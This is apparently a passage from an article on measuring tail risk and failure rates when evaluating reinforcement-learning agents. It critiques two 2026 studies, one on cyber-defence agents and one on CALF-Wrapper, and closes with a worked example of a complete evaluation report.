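The total error, Σ σ_g²/n_g, is lowest when the number of samples for each pair, n_g, is proportional to its standard deviation, σ_g. With 400 samples and two pairs whose standard deviations are 1 and 3, an equal split gives 1/200 + 9/200 = 0.05. A split of 100 and 300 gives 1/100 + 9/300 = 0.04, which is 20% lower.

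On a slippery version of cliff walking, the method's squared error for the worst 10% of episodes was 76% lower than the error from sampling complete episodes with the same total number of steps, and 41% lower than the error from sampling pairs according to how often the policy visits them. Part of the advantage over complete episodes comes from choosing where to sample, which isn't possible for most physical systems.

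The pilot can also make estimates less accurate than equal sampling would. In a test where all pairs mattered equally, the method's error was more than four times that of equal sampling. The method also did worse for two of six language models that repeatedly reviewed their answers to exam questions, because small pilots missed rare but important outcomes. Bourigault and colleagues therefore average the method's allocation with one based on visits. This version had less than a tenth of equal sampling's error for all six models. On financial questions, however, sampling complete episodes still worked better for one of the two language models tested.

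They also prove that CVaR sometimes contains no more information than the mean. If returns below the maximum x\* are rarer than the chosen worst share α, then

CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) x\*) / α.

The ordinary agent in the worked example meets this condition for α = 10%, because only 5% of its episodes score below 100. Its CVaR is (93.6 − 0.9 × 100) / 0.1 = 36, which equals the average of its 100 worst episodes. When the condition holds, the best samples for estimating the mean are also best for estimating CVaR. This allocation minimises the error in CVaR, so an evaluator who wants to estimate how often the agent fails would need a different one.

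### Two reports from 2026

Bates and colleagues used many training runs in their cyber-defence experiments but didn't count failures. Malaniya and colleagues counted failures in their CALF-Wrapper experiments, but the policies they tested came from only one training run per task.

Bates and colleagues compare agents trained with different rewards, so they can't use the rewards as a common measure. Instead, they score each step by the highest number of compromised machines at any point during it. This count includes machines that an attacker takes over and the defender restores before the step ends, which ordinary scores leave out. They also report the number of training runs (25) and evaluation episodes (1,000), 95% confidence intervals, and a CVaR for the worst 5%.

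This 5% is ambiguous. The main definition averages over the worst episodes of a trained policy, but an appendix describes the same measure as covering the worst 5% of policies. With 25 policies, that would be roughly the worst one. There is also no explanation of how the confidence intervals were calculated, so readers can't tell whether they reflect variation between episodes, between training runs or both.

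This matters because the tail changes one of the main conclusions. Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards that depend only on whether the network is safe, partly because these led to lower risk in most tests. In a more realistic network with 13 machines, the results for two of the rewards were:

| Reward used in training | Mean compromised machines | Worst 5% | Attacks on the main server per episode |
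|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward for a safe network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| The environment's standard reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The simple reward has a better mean but a worse tail, and attackers reached their final target, the main server, about nine times as often with it. Bates and colleagues acknowledge the worse tail in the appendix and suggest that further tuning might fix it.

An average of 0.28 attacks on the main server per episode doesn't give the share of episodes with an attack. Each episode has 100 steps, so the share could be as high as 28%, if no episode had more than one attack, or as low as about 0.3%, if the attacks filled nearly every step of a few episodes. Defining an attack on the main server as a failure and counting the episodes with at least one would have given the share.

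Malaniya and colleagues define failure as an episode in which the policy does not reach the goal. For each setting, they report the mean return with an interval and the share of 100 episodes that reached the goal. They give the same figures for the learned policy and the fallback policy alone. They adjust their tests of return for the number of comparisons and note that the results hold only for the trained policies they selected. They also warn against treating failure to reach the goal as a violation of safety limits.

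Their results show why readers need both return and failure rate. In one task, a robot can collect treasure on the way to its goal. With the wrapper in its "Balanced" setting, the mean return was 34.3 and the robot reached the goal in 98% of episodes. In the "High" setting, the mean return was almost the same, 34.0, but the robot reached the goal in only 6% of episodes.

Malaniya and colleagues do not report intervals for their goal-reaching rates. Their recommended setting, "Guarded", reached the goal in every episode of all 12 main evaluations (four tasks with three learned policies each). With 100 episodes per evaluation, each result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

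Pooling all 1,200 episodes would lower the limit to 0.25%, but only for the average over the 12 evaluations. Even this limit may be too low, because the fallback policy's results are identical in all three evaluations of each task, which suggests that all three used the same 100 starts.

Small differences in failure counts can also affect rankings. Malaniya and colleagues rank methods by goal-reaching rate and use return only to break ties. In one cart-pole evaluation, the "Moderate" setting had a higher mean return than "Balanced" but ranked below it because "Moderate" failed in one of 100 episodes and "Balanced" failed in none. The exact confidence interval for one failure in 100 episodes is 0.03% to 5.4%, so this difference is far too small to show which setting is more reliable.

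### A completed report

To interpret a failure rate, readers need to know the rewards, the baseline and the rule used to set the threshold. They also need to know that the evaluator fixed this rule before testing the agents. The numbers of episodes and training runs show whether a result applies to one policy or to a training method. Readers can use the failure counts to calculate their own uncertainty intervals. The mean return helps them identify an agent that is safe only because it does nothing, and failure counts at other thresholds show whether the agents' ranking depends on the chosen threshold.

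For the worked example, suppose the evaluator set the major-failure threshold using 1,000 earlier baseline episodes and then ran each policy for 1,000 new ones, with the results given at the start. The report could begin with these details:

- Rewards: a perfect episode scores 100, doing nothing scores 0 and the worst outcome scores −100.
- Baseline: the simple policy that the evaluator already trusts.
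- Major failure: a return below 40, the baseline's 5th percentile in the earlier episodes.
- Catastrophic failure: a return below 0, the result of doing nothing.
- Timing: the evaluator published both thresholds and the length of the test before running the new episodes.
- Starts: random and independent for each policy.

The results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Baseline policy | Ordinary agent | Cautious agent |
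|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1 | 1 |
| Test episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean return | 57.7 (57.2 to 58.2) | 93.6 (91.7 to 95.5) | 73.7 (73.1 to 74.3) |
| Major failures | 10 | 50 | 2 |
| Major failure rate | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.5%) | 0.2% (0.02% to 0.7%) |
| Catastrophic failures | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Catastrophic failure rate | 0% (0% to 0.4%) | 2.0% (1.2% to 3.1%) | 0.2% (0.02% to 0.7%) |
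| Returns below 20 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Returns below 60 | 100 | 50 | 30 |

With one training run per agent, these results apply only to the two trained policies. They show that the cautious agent has fewer catastrophes than the ordinary one and a mean return about 20 points lower, but not whether it has more catastrophes than the baseline. If the cautious agent's true rate is 0.2% and the baseline's is zero, running each for 3,000 episodes would produce about six catastrophes, all from the cautious agent. If the rates were equal, all six would come from the same policy only about 3% of the time.
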